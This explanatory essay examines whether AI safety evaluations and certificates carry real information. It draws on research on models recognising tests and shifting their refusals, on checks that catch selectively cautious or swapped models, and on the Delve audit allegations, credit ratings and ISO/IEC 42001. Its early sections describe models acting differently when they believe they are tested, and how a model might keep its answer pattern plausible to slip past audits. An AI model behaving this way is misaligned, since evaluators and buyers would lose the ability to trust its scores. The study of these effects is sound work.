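Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, first asked 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters whether conversation transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, when luck alone would have produced about two. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by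 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

Much of this ability came from recognising the format. Benchmarks tend to have multiple-choice options and tidy wording. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which some tests had casual wording and some ordinary requests had a benchmark's layout. On these, the best score fell to 0.622. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had been recognising little besides the layout. This is mildly good news for examiners, because a test's layout is easier to disguise than its purpose.

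Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. The researchers measure the change with what they call the safety validity gap:

SVG = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

Here S is a safety measure, such as the refusal rate, and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts for the same request, one more test-like than the other. As with contamination, the reasoning is that a score reflecting a stable disposition should stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

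The most quotable result is that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a task was presented as hypothetical instead of real. It comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 2,587 pairs of prompts. Refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but outright compliance hardly moved, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all of the change went into ambiguous answers, which rose from 72.1% to 77.6%. The framing changed the model's behaviour, but the result doesn't show a 5.8-point rise in harmful behaviour.

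In a broader experiment, researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, in the original wording and with four other framings. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a statistically significant change in compliance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the researchers searched the answers for key phrases instead of having a language model judge them, they found only one such change. The rates barely moved on harmless prompts, so the measuring procedure did not produce the differences.

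Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely a model behaves outside the test, but their own averages don't support this as a general rule. Models complied least when told that the situation was real (12.2% of requests), compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer and 18.0% with the original wording. Telling a model that a request is real is not the same as deploying it, though, and individual models varied widely. A hypothetical framing, for example, raised the compliance of Qwen2 7B by 30.1 points. An investigator who uses the gap should keep its sign, which the formula discards, because a model that is safer outside the test poses a different problem from one that is more dangerous there.

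Awareness of being tested may not cause refusals, even when the two rise and fall together. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model remarked that it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning, then held those neurons at their ordinary level. The share of answers with such remarks fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

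In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. Written remarks about tests accounted for only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half of it happened because the same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers left that push in place and suppressed the neurons' other effects, roughly half of the lost refusals came back.

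This complicates two common methods. Leaving out answers that mention a test, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, may not remove all the influence of awareness. If refusals fall after researchers suppress a model's awareness, that doesn't prove the model was refusing only because it thought it was being tested, since the intervention may have weakened refusal itself. Feng and colleagues also found that the OLMo 3 models mentioned being tested substantially more often after a final stage of reinforcement learning than after the two earlier stages. If other models follow the same pattern, the problem will grow as developers do more reinforcement learning.

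### Checks on a single model

Averages over many models don't help a buyer who has doubts about one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used their estimates of item difficulty to audit individual models. They needed models known to be misbehaving, so they gave each one a hidden instruction that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the version, the instruction applied to every item, only to items about the kind of harm the model handled worst, or only to items with a trigger phrase.

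The simplest check looks for improbable patterns of answers. Suppose that a model of a certain ability has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. Passing the easy item and failing the hard one has a probability of 0.81. Doing the opposite has a probability of 0.01, although the score is one out of two either way. Over a whole test, the check adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and compares the total with what the model's ability would lead us to expect:

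l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the estimated chance of a pass. A very low l_z means the answers fit together badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any model below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, so by design the check wrongly flags 10% of them. They describe this rate as a policy choice, and an auditor could choose a lower one but would miss more cases.

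| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by answer pattern |
|---|---|
| Only on items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Only on its weakest kind of harm | 90% |
| On every item | 35% |

A model that is more cautious on every item mostly escapes the first check, because its answers look like those of an ordinary, safer model. Comparing it with its past results can expose it. The researchers estimated each model's ability again with a 40-item test and compared the result with an earlier estimate. Caution on every item moved the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, and this second check caught 84% of such cases. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of cases in all three versions. However, if an auditor acts on an alarm from either check, the false alarm rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

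The value of an alarm also depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose 5 models in 100 are selectively cautious, and the answer-pattern check catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other models. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 selectively cautious models and 9.5 of the other 95. Only about a third of the flagged models would be selectively cautious, so a flag is a reasonable basis for examining a model more closely but a poor one for accusing it of misbehaviour.

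A different fraud is to have one model tested and sell access to another. Ability estimates usually reveal a swap, since a 40-item test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in the other 41 pairs had similar abilities but still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. An auditor who has kept the original answers can therefore use them as a fingerprint. In a trial with new answers from 16 online services, fingerprints correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind the services.

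All of the extra caution in this study came from an instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model trained to deceive its examiners could be harder to catch. For example, it could keep its answer pattern plausible by adding caution in proportion to each item's difficulty. The comparison with past results is also limited because it needs an earlier estimate from when the model behaved normally, and a model that has been cautious in every test since its release has no such estimate.

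### The allegations against Delve

With certificates and attestations, the worry is that nobody did the test. The most prominent recent accusation concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies through compliance audits. Its main product is for SOC 2, an audit in which an accounting firm reports on how well a company protects data. SOC 2 covers security, not AI safety, but according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the companies affected include well-known AI start-ups.

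In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former client published the accusations in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The author alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, gave clients invented records such as board minutes, and relied on audit firms that approved the results without real scrutiny. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports.

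DeepDelver found one stock sentence about security software in 493 of 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and another, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* presents this as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical, which is the best-known version of the figure but a broader claim than the count supports. The shared sentences show that the drafts came from a common template, but not that the audits were fake, since any firm that writes hundreds of similar reports will reuse text.

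Another of DeepDelver's findings is harder to explain. The drafts included 259 Type II reports, which cover whether security measures worked over a period, here about three months. All 259 stated that four of the measures could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no client had suffered a security incident or a cyber incident, made a significant change in key staff, or lost a customer. If each client independently had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change in key staff, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. Even if the chance were 99% for each client, it would be only 7% for the whole group, before taking into account that none of them reportedly lost a customer either.

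DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems. Somebody had apparently tested the spreadsheet by entering text such as "sdf" as a company's name. Those rows had produced draft auditor's reports too, which can't have been based on an examination of the companies because the companies didn't exist.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusations. It says that Delve only prepares drafts, while independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and issue the final reports. It attributes overlapping language to common standards, and describes the prepared minutes and policies as starting points that clients must edit. This explains the shared sentences well, but it explains the 259 identical findings only if they were placeholders and auditors later wrote their own. Comparing each client's drafts with the signed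 reports would show whether the auditors did so.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced free repeat audits for active clients, the removal of some audit firms, and a halt to any automation involving audits. He also accused the source of buying Delve's product under false pretences, stealing data and running a smear campaign with fabricated claims and material taken out of context.

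If he is right about the theft, Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet is genuine, because it was among the stolen data. Both sides therefore agree that the drafts exist. The claims that auditors signed reports without testing anything, and that Delve intended them to, are still allegations. WeMoral reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that a class action followed. Neither would establish that the audits were fraudulent, even if confirmed.

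### Looking across files

The accounting profession has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a sample of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA, the profession's national body, told reviewers what to do about firms that carry out many SOC 2 audits using outside software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If a firm's audits have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures because it didn't adapt them to each client, they are "nonconforming", meaning they don't meet professional standards.

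The guidance warns that reading one audit file is often not enough. A report made from a template can look respectable, and reviewers can see the fault only by comparing it with a report on a different company. When reviewers see signs of elevated risk, they should pull several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm and compare them with one another and with earlier years. They should also ask whether the firm had enough time to do the work. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) treats the hours spent on SOC 2 audits as a risk factor in itself.

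A buyer usually sees only one supplier's report, so they can't make this comparison. IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten of their own security measures at random and check that each has up-to-date evidence. A buyer could ask a supplier to do the same. This takes more effort than reading a certificate, but it tests the underlying facts. A forger would have to prepare evidence for every measure to be sure of passing.

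### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Nobody has yet compared Delve's drafts with an independent inspection of the companies. Economists made that kind of comparison for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

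*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so plants couldn't choose their auditors or withhold payment. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

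Under the existing system, nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the engineers measured the same kind of emissions, only about a fifth of the readings fell in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit, while the engineers' figure was 59%. The audits therefore caught at most 7 of every 59 offenders, a sensitivity of about 12%.

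This conclusion depends on the repeat measurements. Real emissions can cluster just below a limit, because a plant has every reason to clean its smoke just enough to comply. If that had been the explanation, the engineers would have found the same cluster when they repeated the measurements.

Under the reforms, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to learn the truth. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part might see a much smaller improvement.

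In AI, a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also chooses and pays its certifier. This doesn't prove that the certificates are false. Certifiers have reputations to protect, but so did Gujarat's auditors, and only outside measurements revealed how little that had restrained them.

### Too little variation

The Delve drafts and the Gujarat readings both aroused suspicion because they varied less than real results would. Companies lose customers and staff at different times, and chimneys produce different amounts of smoke. Someone who invents results has to invent this variation too, and repeating a safe answer is easier. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be a series of reports on quite different systems that all list the same exceptions, or scores in the same narrow range just above a pass mark.

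An investigator can't apply this test without some idea of how much variation to expect. In Gujarat, the engineers found this out by measuring again. For Delve, the estimate comes from general knowledge of how often companies change staff, which is enough to make 259 identical findings look very strange but not to calculate a reliable probability. The test is also of little use against contamination or selective caution, because these produce unexpected differences between two sets of questions, or between easy and hard items, rather than unexpected similarity.

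### Can a flawed process give a true result?

Critics of the fourth view point out that a bad procedure can still produce a correct answer. A company may have excellent security even if its report was copied from a template. A model that recognises a test and refuses a dangerous request might also have refused it without recognising the test. Rejecting such results seems to penalise good systems because someone else was careless.

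The criticism is right that an unsound audit can reach a true result, but wrong to treat that result as evidence. If an auditor passes every system without looking, safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to pass (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a buyer learns nothing from a pass, even one that happens to be correct.

In Gujarat, auditors reported that 93 of every 100 plants complied with the particulate limit. At most 41 of those reports were true, and at least 52 of the 59 plants that exceeded the limit also received a clean report. A clean report was therefore at most 1.13 times as likely for a compliant plant as for an offender, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from the reports about which plants complied.

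When a result is discredited, a buyer should therefore usually go back to their estimate from before the test of how likely the system is to be safe. The discredited result isn't a reason to treat the system as unsafe, unless the certificate has come to attract worse companies, as TRUSTe's seal appears to have done. Holding the certificate then counts against a company.

Some flaws also leave a result partly usable. A contaminated benchmark may still separate the worst systems from the rest, and a model's score on a new, equivalent benchmark can replace the inflated one. The fourth view is most persuasive when its supporters can estimate how much a flaw changed the result, as the engineers in Gujarat did. If they can show only that a procedure was irregular, they have a good reason to demand another test, but they don't yet know what the result would be.

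## Fifth view: informed buyers, lenders and insurers must still act on the signal

On the fifth view, the best evidence of whether a certificate still carries information is how informed buyers, lenders and insurers respond to it. A bank that lends on the strength of a certificate will lose money if it judges wrongly, so it has good reason to find out whether the certificate means anything. It may also know how the auditor works and which of the auditor's other clients failed. The certificate still carries information if a good result gets a company better terms than a poor one, and it has failed if informed parties treat both results alike.

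The terms that buyers, lenders and insurers offer matter more than the demand for certificates because, as Spence showed, demand can stay strong after a certificate has stopped working. Galdin and Silbert's $26 figure for tailored job applications is closer to what the fifth view requires, because it measures how much a better signal was worth to the people relying on it.

Economists have studied this most thoroughly with credit ratings. A rating is an agency's published grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA down to D for default. Ratings of BBB− and above are called investment grade, and lower ratings are called speculative grade. The borrower usually pays the agency, and investors see the rating for free.

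### Event studies

An event study measures how far prices move when an agency changes a rating. The researcher compares prices shortly before and after each change, subtracts the movement of the whole market if there is a suitable index, and averages the results. If investors learn nothing from downgrades, the average for downgrades should be close to zero. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) reviews this research and cites a study of Moody's rating changes from 1970 to 1997, in which share prices fell by an average of 1.97% over three days around a downgrade and rose by 0.48% around an upgrade.

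A rating agency often downgrades a company just after bad news, so a fall in the company's bond price may be a response to the news rather than the downgrade. A change Moody's made in 1982 helps separate the two. It split its broad grades into finer ones, such as A into A1, A2 and A3, when nothing had changed at the companies. Bond prices still rose when the finer grade was better than investors had expected and fell when it was worse.

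Researchers test whether a signal has weakened by comparing how prices respond to it in different periods, and the answer can depend on which periods they choose. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue and penalise American rating agencies for ratings that proved too generous. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% after. They concluded that agencies had started to lower ratings to protect themselves, and that investors took downgrades less seriously as a result.

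Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, found the opposite for the same kind of bonds, those of non-financial companies. The average fall grew from 0.70% to 1.10%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different baselines. Jankowitsch and colleagues used the years before the financial crisis, while Dimitrov and colleagues used January 2006 to July 2010, which includes the crisis, when Jankowitsch and colleagues found the strongest reactions. But Dimitrov and colleagues still got similar results after adjusting for economic conditions, so the baseline may not be the whole explanation.

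Dimitrov and colleagues also defined a false warning as a speculative-grade rating not followed by default within a year. After adjusting for the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high under the new law. But defaults are so rare that most speculative-grade ratings count as false warnings on this definition, so the increase may reflect little more than lower ratings.

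A weak price reaction can also mean that a rating is late. If investors have already worked out that a company is in trouble, they learn nothing new from the downgrade, even though it is correct. Someone who hadn't followed the company could still use the rating to separate safe borrowers from risky ones.

### The yield regression

The second method looks at the interest investors demand. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid. Its spread is the yield minus that of a government bond of similar length, so it is roughly the extra return investors require for taking the risk. Researchers estimate an equation of this form:

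spread = α + β × rating + γ × other facts + error

The rating is a number, higher for better ratings. The other facts, which investors can look up for themselves, include the company's debts and profits and the length of the bond. The coefficient β measures how much the spread changes with each step up in the rating when everything else in the equation stays the same. It is normally negative, because investors accept less interest from a borrower with a better rating.

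Suppose two bonds are alike except that one is rated A and the other BBB, three steps lower. The table shows what happens as the coefficient shrinks towards zero, with spreads in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Coefficient per step | Spread, A | Spread, BBB | Extra yearly interest on $1 million at BBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 | 150 | 225 | $7,500 |
| −10 | 150 | 180 | $3,000 |
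| 0 | 150 | 150 | $0 |

In the last row, investors ignore the rating. The first row is realistic, because *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that one step in the rating cost borrowers 20 to 30 basis points on average when they issued new bonds.

The coefficient depends on the price of risk as well as the quality of the rating. In a boom, lenders may charge little extra for a risk they understand well, so the coefficient shrinks even if the ratings are as good as ever. Ahmed partly adjusts for this by dividing each year's coefficient by that year's average spread. Another check is to measure how much of the variation in spreads the ratings explain.

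### What happened when Fitch grew

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) documents the clearest measured decline of a certificate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had long dominated the American ratings market. Fitch, a third agency, was much smaller until it raised new capital in 1989 and began a series of mergers in 1997. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

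Fitch grew more in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in the part of the transport industry that includes airlines and pipelines it rose only from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in the industries where Fitch's share grew more. A trend that affected all industries equally couldn't produce such a difference.

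They found that when Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, as if about one company in five had moved up a step. When they compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its financial accounts, the figure was about one in nine. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

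Ratings also became less closely related to yields. In Becker and Milbourn's sample of about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies, the coefficient on the rating was about a third smaller in industries and years where Fitch had a high market share (31%, the 75th percentile) than where it had a low one (13%, the 25th). In the half of the sample with less competition, ratings explained 14.1% of the variation in spreads that other facts left unexplained, compared with 8.1% in the half with more.

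Finally, ratings became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative-grade rating from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that the division into two grades said nothing about default. The paper's coefficients imply roughly these default rates:

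| Fitch's share | Speculative grade | Investment grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2 |

The ratio fell partly because far fewer speculative-grade companies defaulted, which could reflect calmer years or safer industries, and this calculation doesn't adjust for either. After Becker and Milbourn adjusted for year, industry and company accounts, the link between ratings and default was still almost two-thirds weaker where Fitch was strong. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 200 defaults. In their strictest version, which let the link between ratings and default differ by year and by industry, the result was significant only at the 10% level.

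The default data make this study especially valuable. Higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer, and a smaller yield coefficient alone could have meant that investors had become careless or were demanding less compensation for risk. None of these explains why the ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Investors gave ratings less weight in the same kinds of industries and years in which ratings predicted default less well, as supporters of the fifth view would expect. The prices were also available immediately, whereas the defaults took up to three years to appear.

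It is less certain that Fitch caused the decline. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation when competition reduces the future profits from a good one. They considered whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict, but accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries as elsewhere. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the rise in ratings and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

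That seriously challenges the claim that competition inflates ratings, but it matters less to an investor who only wants to know whether ratings still predict default. If they predicted it poorly where Fitch was strong, the investor should have relied on them less there, whatever the reason.

### Competition from banks

Ahmed models a different kind of competition, between rating agencies and banks. Bond investors depend on ratings, but a bank can examine a borrower for itself. If ratings don't distinguish a strong company from weak ones, the company can borrow from a bank and stop paying for a rating. In the model, an agency facing this threat makes its ratings more informative to keep its best customers.

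Ahmed tested the idea on two events that made bank loans easier to get, relative to bond finance, for some companies but not others. In 1989 the collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment bank, temporarily shut down the market for speculative-grade bonds. Afterwards, each rating step cost speculative-grade borrowers 20 to 24 basis points more, an increase of about half the average cost at the time. Investment-grade borrowers saw no significant change. In 1994 a new law let banks open branches across state lines, which mainly helped young companies that had depended on local banks. Ratings then became more informative for companies that had first issued securities to the public within the previous five years, but not for those that had done so 10 to 15 years earlier.

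This evidence is weaker than Becker and Milbourn's because Ahmed didn't check the ratings against later defaults. After Drexel's collapse, investors may have charged more for the same risk, which would also have increased the coefficient. Few companies issued speculative-grade bonds in the months after the collapse, and the result for 1989 disappeared when Ahmed widened the study period to five years.

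The two studies are compatible because they involve different kinds of competition. Fitch competed with the other agencies for borrowers' fees, which an agency can win by rating generously. The banks competed with the bond market for the borrowers themselves, and an agency can't keep a strong borrower by giving weak ones the same good rating. An AI certifier might face similar pressure if large customers could test systems themselves, because developers of safer systems would then have less need for a certificate that didn't distinguish their systems from less safe ones.

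### The top-rated securities of 2005–2007

The most costly failure of ratings involved securities that banks built from mortgages and other debts. One such security, the collateralised debt obligation, is a bundle of debts divided into slices called tranches, and the lower tranches take losses first. Agencies rated many of the upper tranches AAA, the same grade as the safest companies. Bae, Driss and Roberts quote the economist Lawrence White's count of tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 with an AAA rating from S&P. By 30 June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of them, and 80% had fallen below investment grade.

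These figures show that the original grade had almost no lasting meaning, but they don't measure investors' losses, because a downgrade is the agency's revised opinion, not a default. There had been earlier signs of trouble. In 2007, 60% of such structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with 1% of corporate bonds. Another study in the review found a correlation of only 0.49 between the share of each deal that was rated AAA and the share that the agency's own risk model would have allowed.

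The conflict of interest was stronger for structured products than for corporate bonds. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and few of them matter much to a rating agency's income. A handful of investment banks put together most of the structured products, and each could take a lot of business to a rival agency. A certifier of advanced AI models would also depend on a small number of large developers. Investors with money at stake kept buying the AAA tranches of structured products, which is a problem for the fifth view.

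### What the same measurement would need in AI

To repeat Becker and Milbourn's study with AI certificates, researchers would need a public register that listed each result's date, the version of the system it covered, the grade, and when the certifier changed or withdrew the grade. Grades would be more useful than a single pass because event studies rely on changes and regressions rely on differences. Neither method could show what a certificate was worth if every supplier held the same one.

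Researchers would also need prices that respond to safety. Bond investors care about default because they bear the loss, but a company that buys a chatbot may lose very little if the chatbot harms a member of the public. The company could sensibly ignore an accurate safety certificate, so its indifference would not show that the certificate had failed. The measurement would work best where the buyer, lender or insurer pays for the harm. In tenders for AI systems, for example, researchers could estimate how much cheaper an uncertified supplier has to be to win. They would have to control for capability, because buyers pay more for a stronger model whether or not it is safer. A developer's share price would be a poor substitute, since it reflects everything the company sells.

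The hardest requirement to meet is a record of later failures, collected in the same way for systems with good and bad results and adjusted for how much people use each one. Without it, AI researchers, like Ahmed, could see that buyers had changed their minds about a certificate but not whether they were right to. Failures may also be too rare to give a quick answer. Becker and Milbourn had about 18,700 yearly observations of companies, and only about 1% of them led to a default within three years. At that rate, a group of 100 AI systems would produce about one failure in three years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting less serious failures, such as those that lead a customer to cancel a contract, but a certificate that predicts these may not predict the disasters people most want to avoid.

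## Does a uniform pass rate show that a signal is empty?

The five views first disagree about what it means when everyone gets the same result. Suppose a buyer is choosing among six AI suppliers, and all six hold the same safety certificate. The first view is that the certificate has failed, because it gives the buyer no reason to prefer any of them. Supporters of the other views would want to know more before concluding that. If all six companies are well run, they should all pass, and failing one just to vary the results would make the certificate worse.

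### Why a universal pass looks empty

The case for calling such a result empty doesn't depend on what the test measures. The information that a result gives about safety can't exceed the uncertainty in the result itself:

I(state; result) ≤ H(result)

If every system passes, anyone can predict the next result without running the test, so H(result) is zero and the test provides no information. At a pass rate of 99%, the test can provide at most 0.081 bits, less than a third of what the early test provided in the example of 100 AI systems.

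The inequality is correct, but it applies only to differences among the systems that took the test. A buyer may also want to know whether those systems are better than systems that didn't take it, or whether the whole group is good enough to use. A universal pass can be evidence on both points if it has an innocent explanation, and defenders of uniform results offer three.

### Every system may have mastered the task

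Akhtar and colleagues rated nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied as highly saturated, but they call saturation "a neutral, not a negative phenomenon". They argue that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that models have solved the task.

A uniform pass rate can be strong evidence that a group of systems is safe, even though it doesn't separate the systems within the group. Suppose 20 systems take the early test, which passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and all 20 pass. That result is about 100 times as likely if all 20 are safe as it is if four are unsafe, because a safe system is 3.17 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (95/30), and 3.17⁴ is about 101. On the later test, which passes 99% of safe systems and 97% of unsafe ones, the same result is less than 1.1 times as likely if all 20 are safe.

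Mastery is therefore a good explanation only if evidence other than the uniform pass rate shows that unsafe systems would still fail the test. Akhtar and colleagues set a similar condition, that the benchmark must be well designed and measure a clearly defined ability, but 40 of their 60 benchmarks had documented faults such as contamination or wrong answers. The faulty benchmarks were saturated more often, though they were also about 21 months older on average, so age may explain the difference.

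Faults in a test can also hide that models have mastered its tasks. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rejects correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often fail. Scores on such a test can level off well below 100% even if the models can do the work.

### Unsafe companies may not apply

A certificate can also be a minimum standard that unsafe companies don't attempt. In Spence's model of education, weak applicants don't attempt the credential, and everyone who attempts it succeeds. The credential therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but an employer who looked only at the 100% success rate might decide that it was worthless.

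The table shows the same idea with the 80 safe and 20 unsafe systems, assuming each belongs to a different company and the certifier approves every applicant.

| | Safe applicants | Unsafe applicants | Pass rate | Likelihood ratio of holding the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe companies mostly stay away | 60 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 100% | 15 |
| Unsafe companies apply as often as safe ones | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 100% | 1 |

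In the first row, 1 of the 61 certified systems is unsafe, compared with 19 of the 39 uncertified ones. In the second row, a fifth of each group is unsafe. The pass rate is the same in both, so you can't tell from it which row describes the market.

But the minimum-standard explanation works only if something deters unsafe companies from applying. In Spence's model, weak applicants are deterred from getting an education because it costs them more. If an audit costs every company about the same, unsafe companies will stay away only if they expect to fail, and they have little reason to expect that from a certifier that has never refused anyone. A defender of this explanation should therefore be able to point to past refusals, or to a requirement that is much more expensive for an unsafe company to meet.

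### The good candidates may have come first

The first companies to apply for a new certificate are often those that already meet most of its requirements, since they have the least work to do. A new certificate could therefore have a perfect pass rate even if its auditors are strict.

Unlike the other two explanations, this one is temporary, because refusals should begin once more ordinary companies apply. If the pool of applicants widens for several years and everyone still passes, either the newcomers are as good as the early ones or the auditors aren't catching the bad ones. A certificate with distinguished early members can later admit less trustworthy ones. Edelman's figures for TRUSTe show more untrustworthy members as the seal spread.

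All three explanations come down to the same claim, that few unsafe systems took the test. If a share b of the systems tested is unsafe, and a share q of all those tested passes, then even if every failure was an unsafe system,

P(pass | unsafe) ≥ 1 − (1 − q)/b

If 99% of the tested systems pass and 20% are unsafe, at least 95% of the unsafe ones passed, so the test is nearly useless. If only 1% are unsafe, that minimum falls to zero, and the test may have caught every unsafe system. People who argue about whether a 99% pass rate is suspiciously high usually disagree about what share of the tested systems is unsafe.

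### Six companies with the same certificate

The six suppliers in the opening example have real counterparts. The think tank CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark".

The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, the policies and procedures it uses to handle the risks of its AI. The organisation has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. ISO (2023) contrasts this approach with looking at the details of specific AI applications. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard doesn't require any specific AI controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a certificate is evidence of a documented and audited process, not that any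 particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a separate security assessment to go with the audit, interprets the standard the same way.

Certifiers' own rules also limit what a certificate can claim. Under the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, as summarised in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. EY CertifyPoint (2026) goes further on a certificate for Google's quality management system, which falls under a different standard, ISO 9001. The firm offers no assurance about how well the organisation performs, because its auditors examine only samples.

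Under the ISO standard, each organisation determines the scope of its own management system, and the six scopes differ. AWS's certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four named services, including the model-hosting service Amazon Bedrock. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's covers its Granite language models. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates Anthropic's entry to 21 October 2025.

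OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the broadest description, putting the company's consumer and business AI products and models in scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is a table that matches products to the standards covering them, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so it is less useful to a buyer who wants to check a particular product.

### Who audits, and what they publish

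ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. Private certifiers carry out the audits, and accreditation bodies, most of them national, check the certifiers. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that the American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman, another private firm, audited IBM. Gauthier and Leist report that the process took under three months and found no nonconformities (unmet requirements). Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that a follow-up audit in November 2025 also had no findings.

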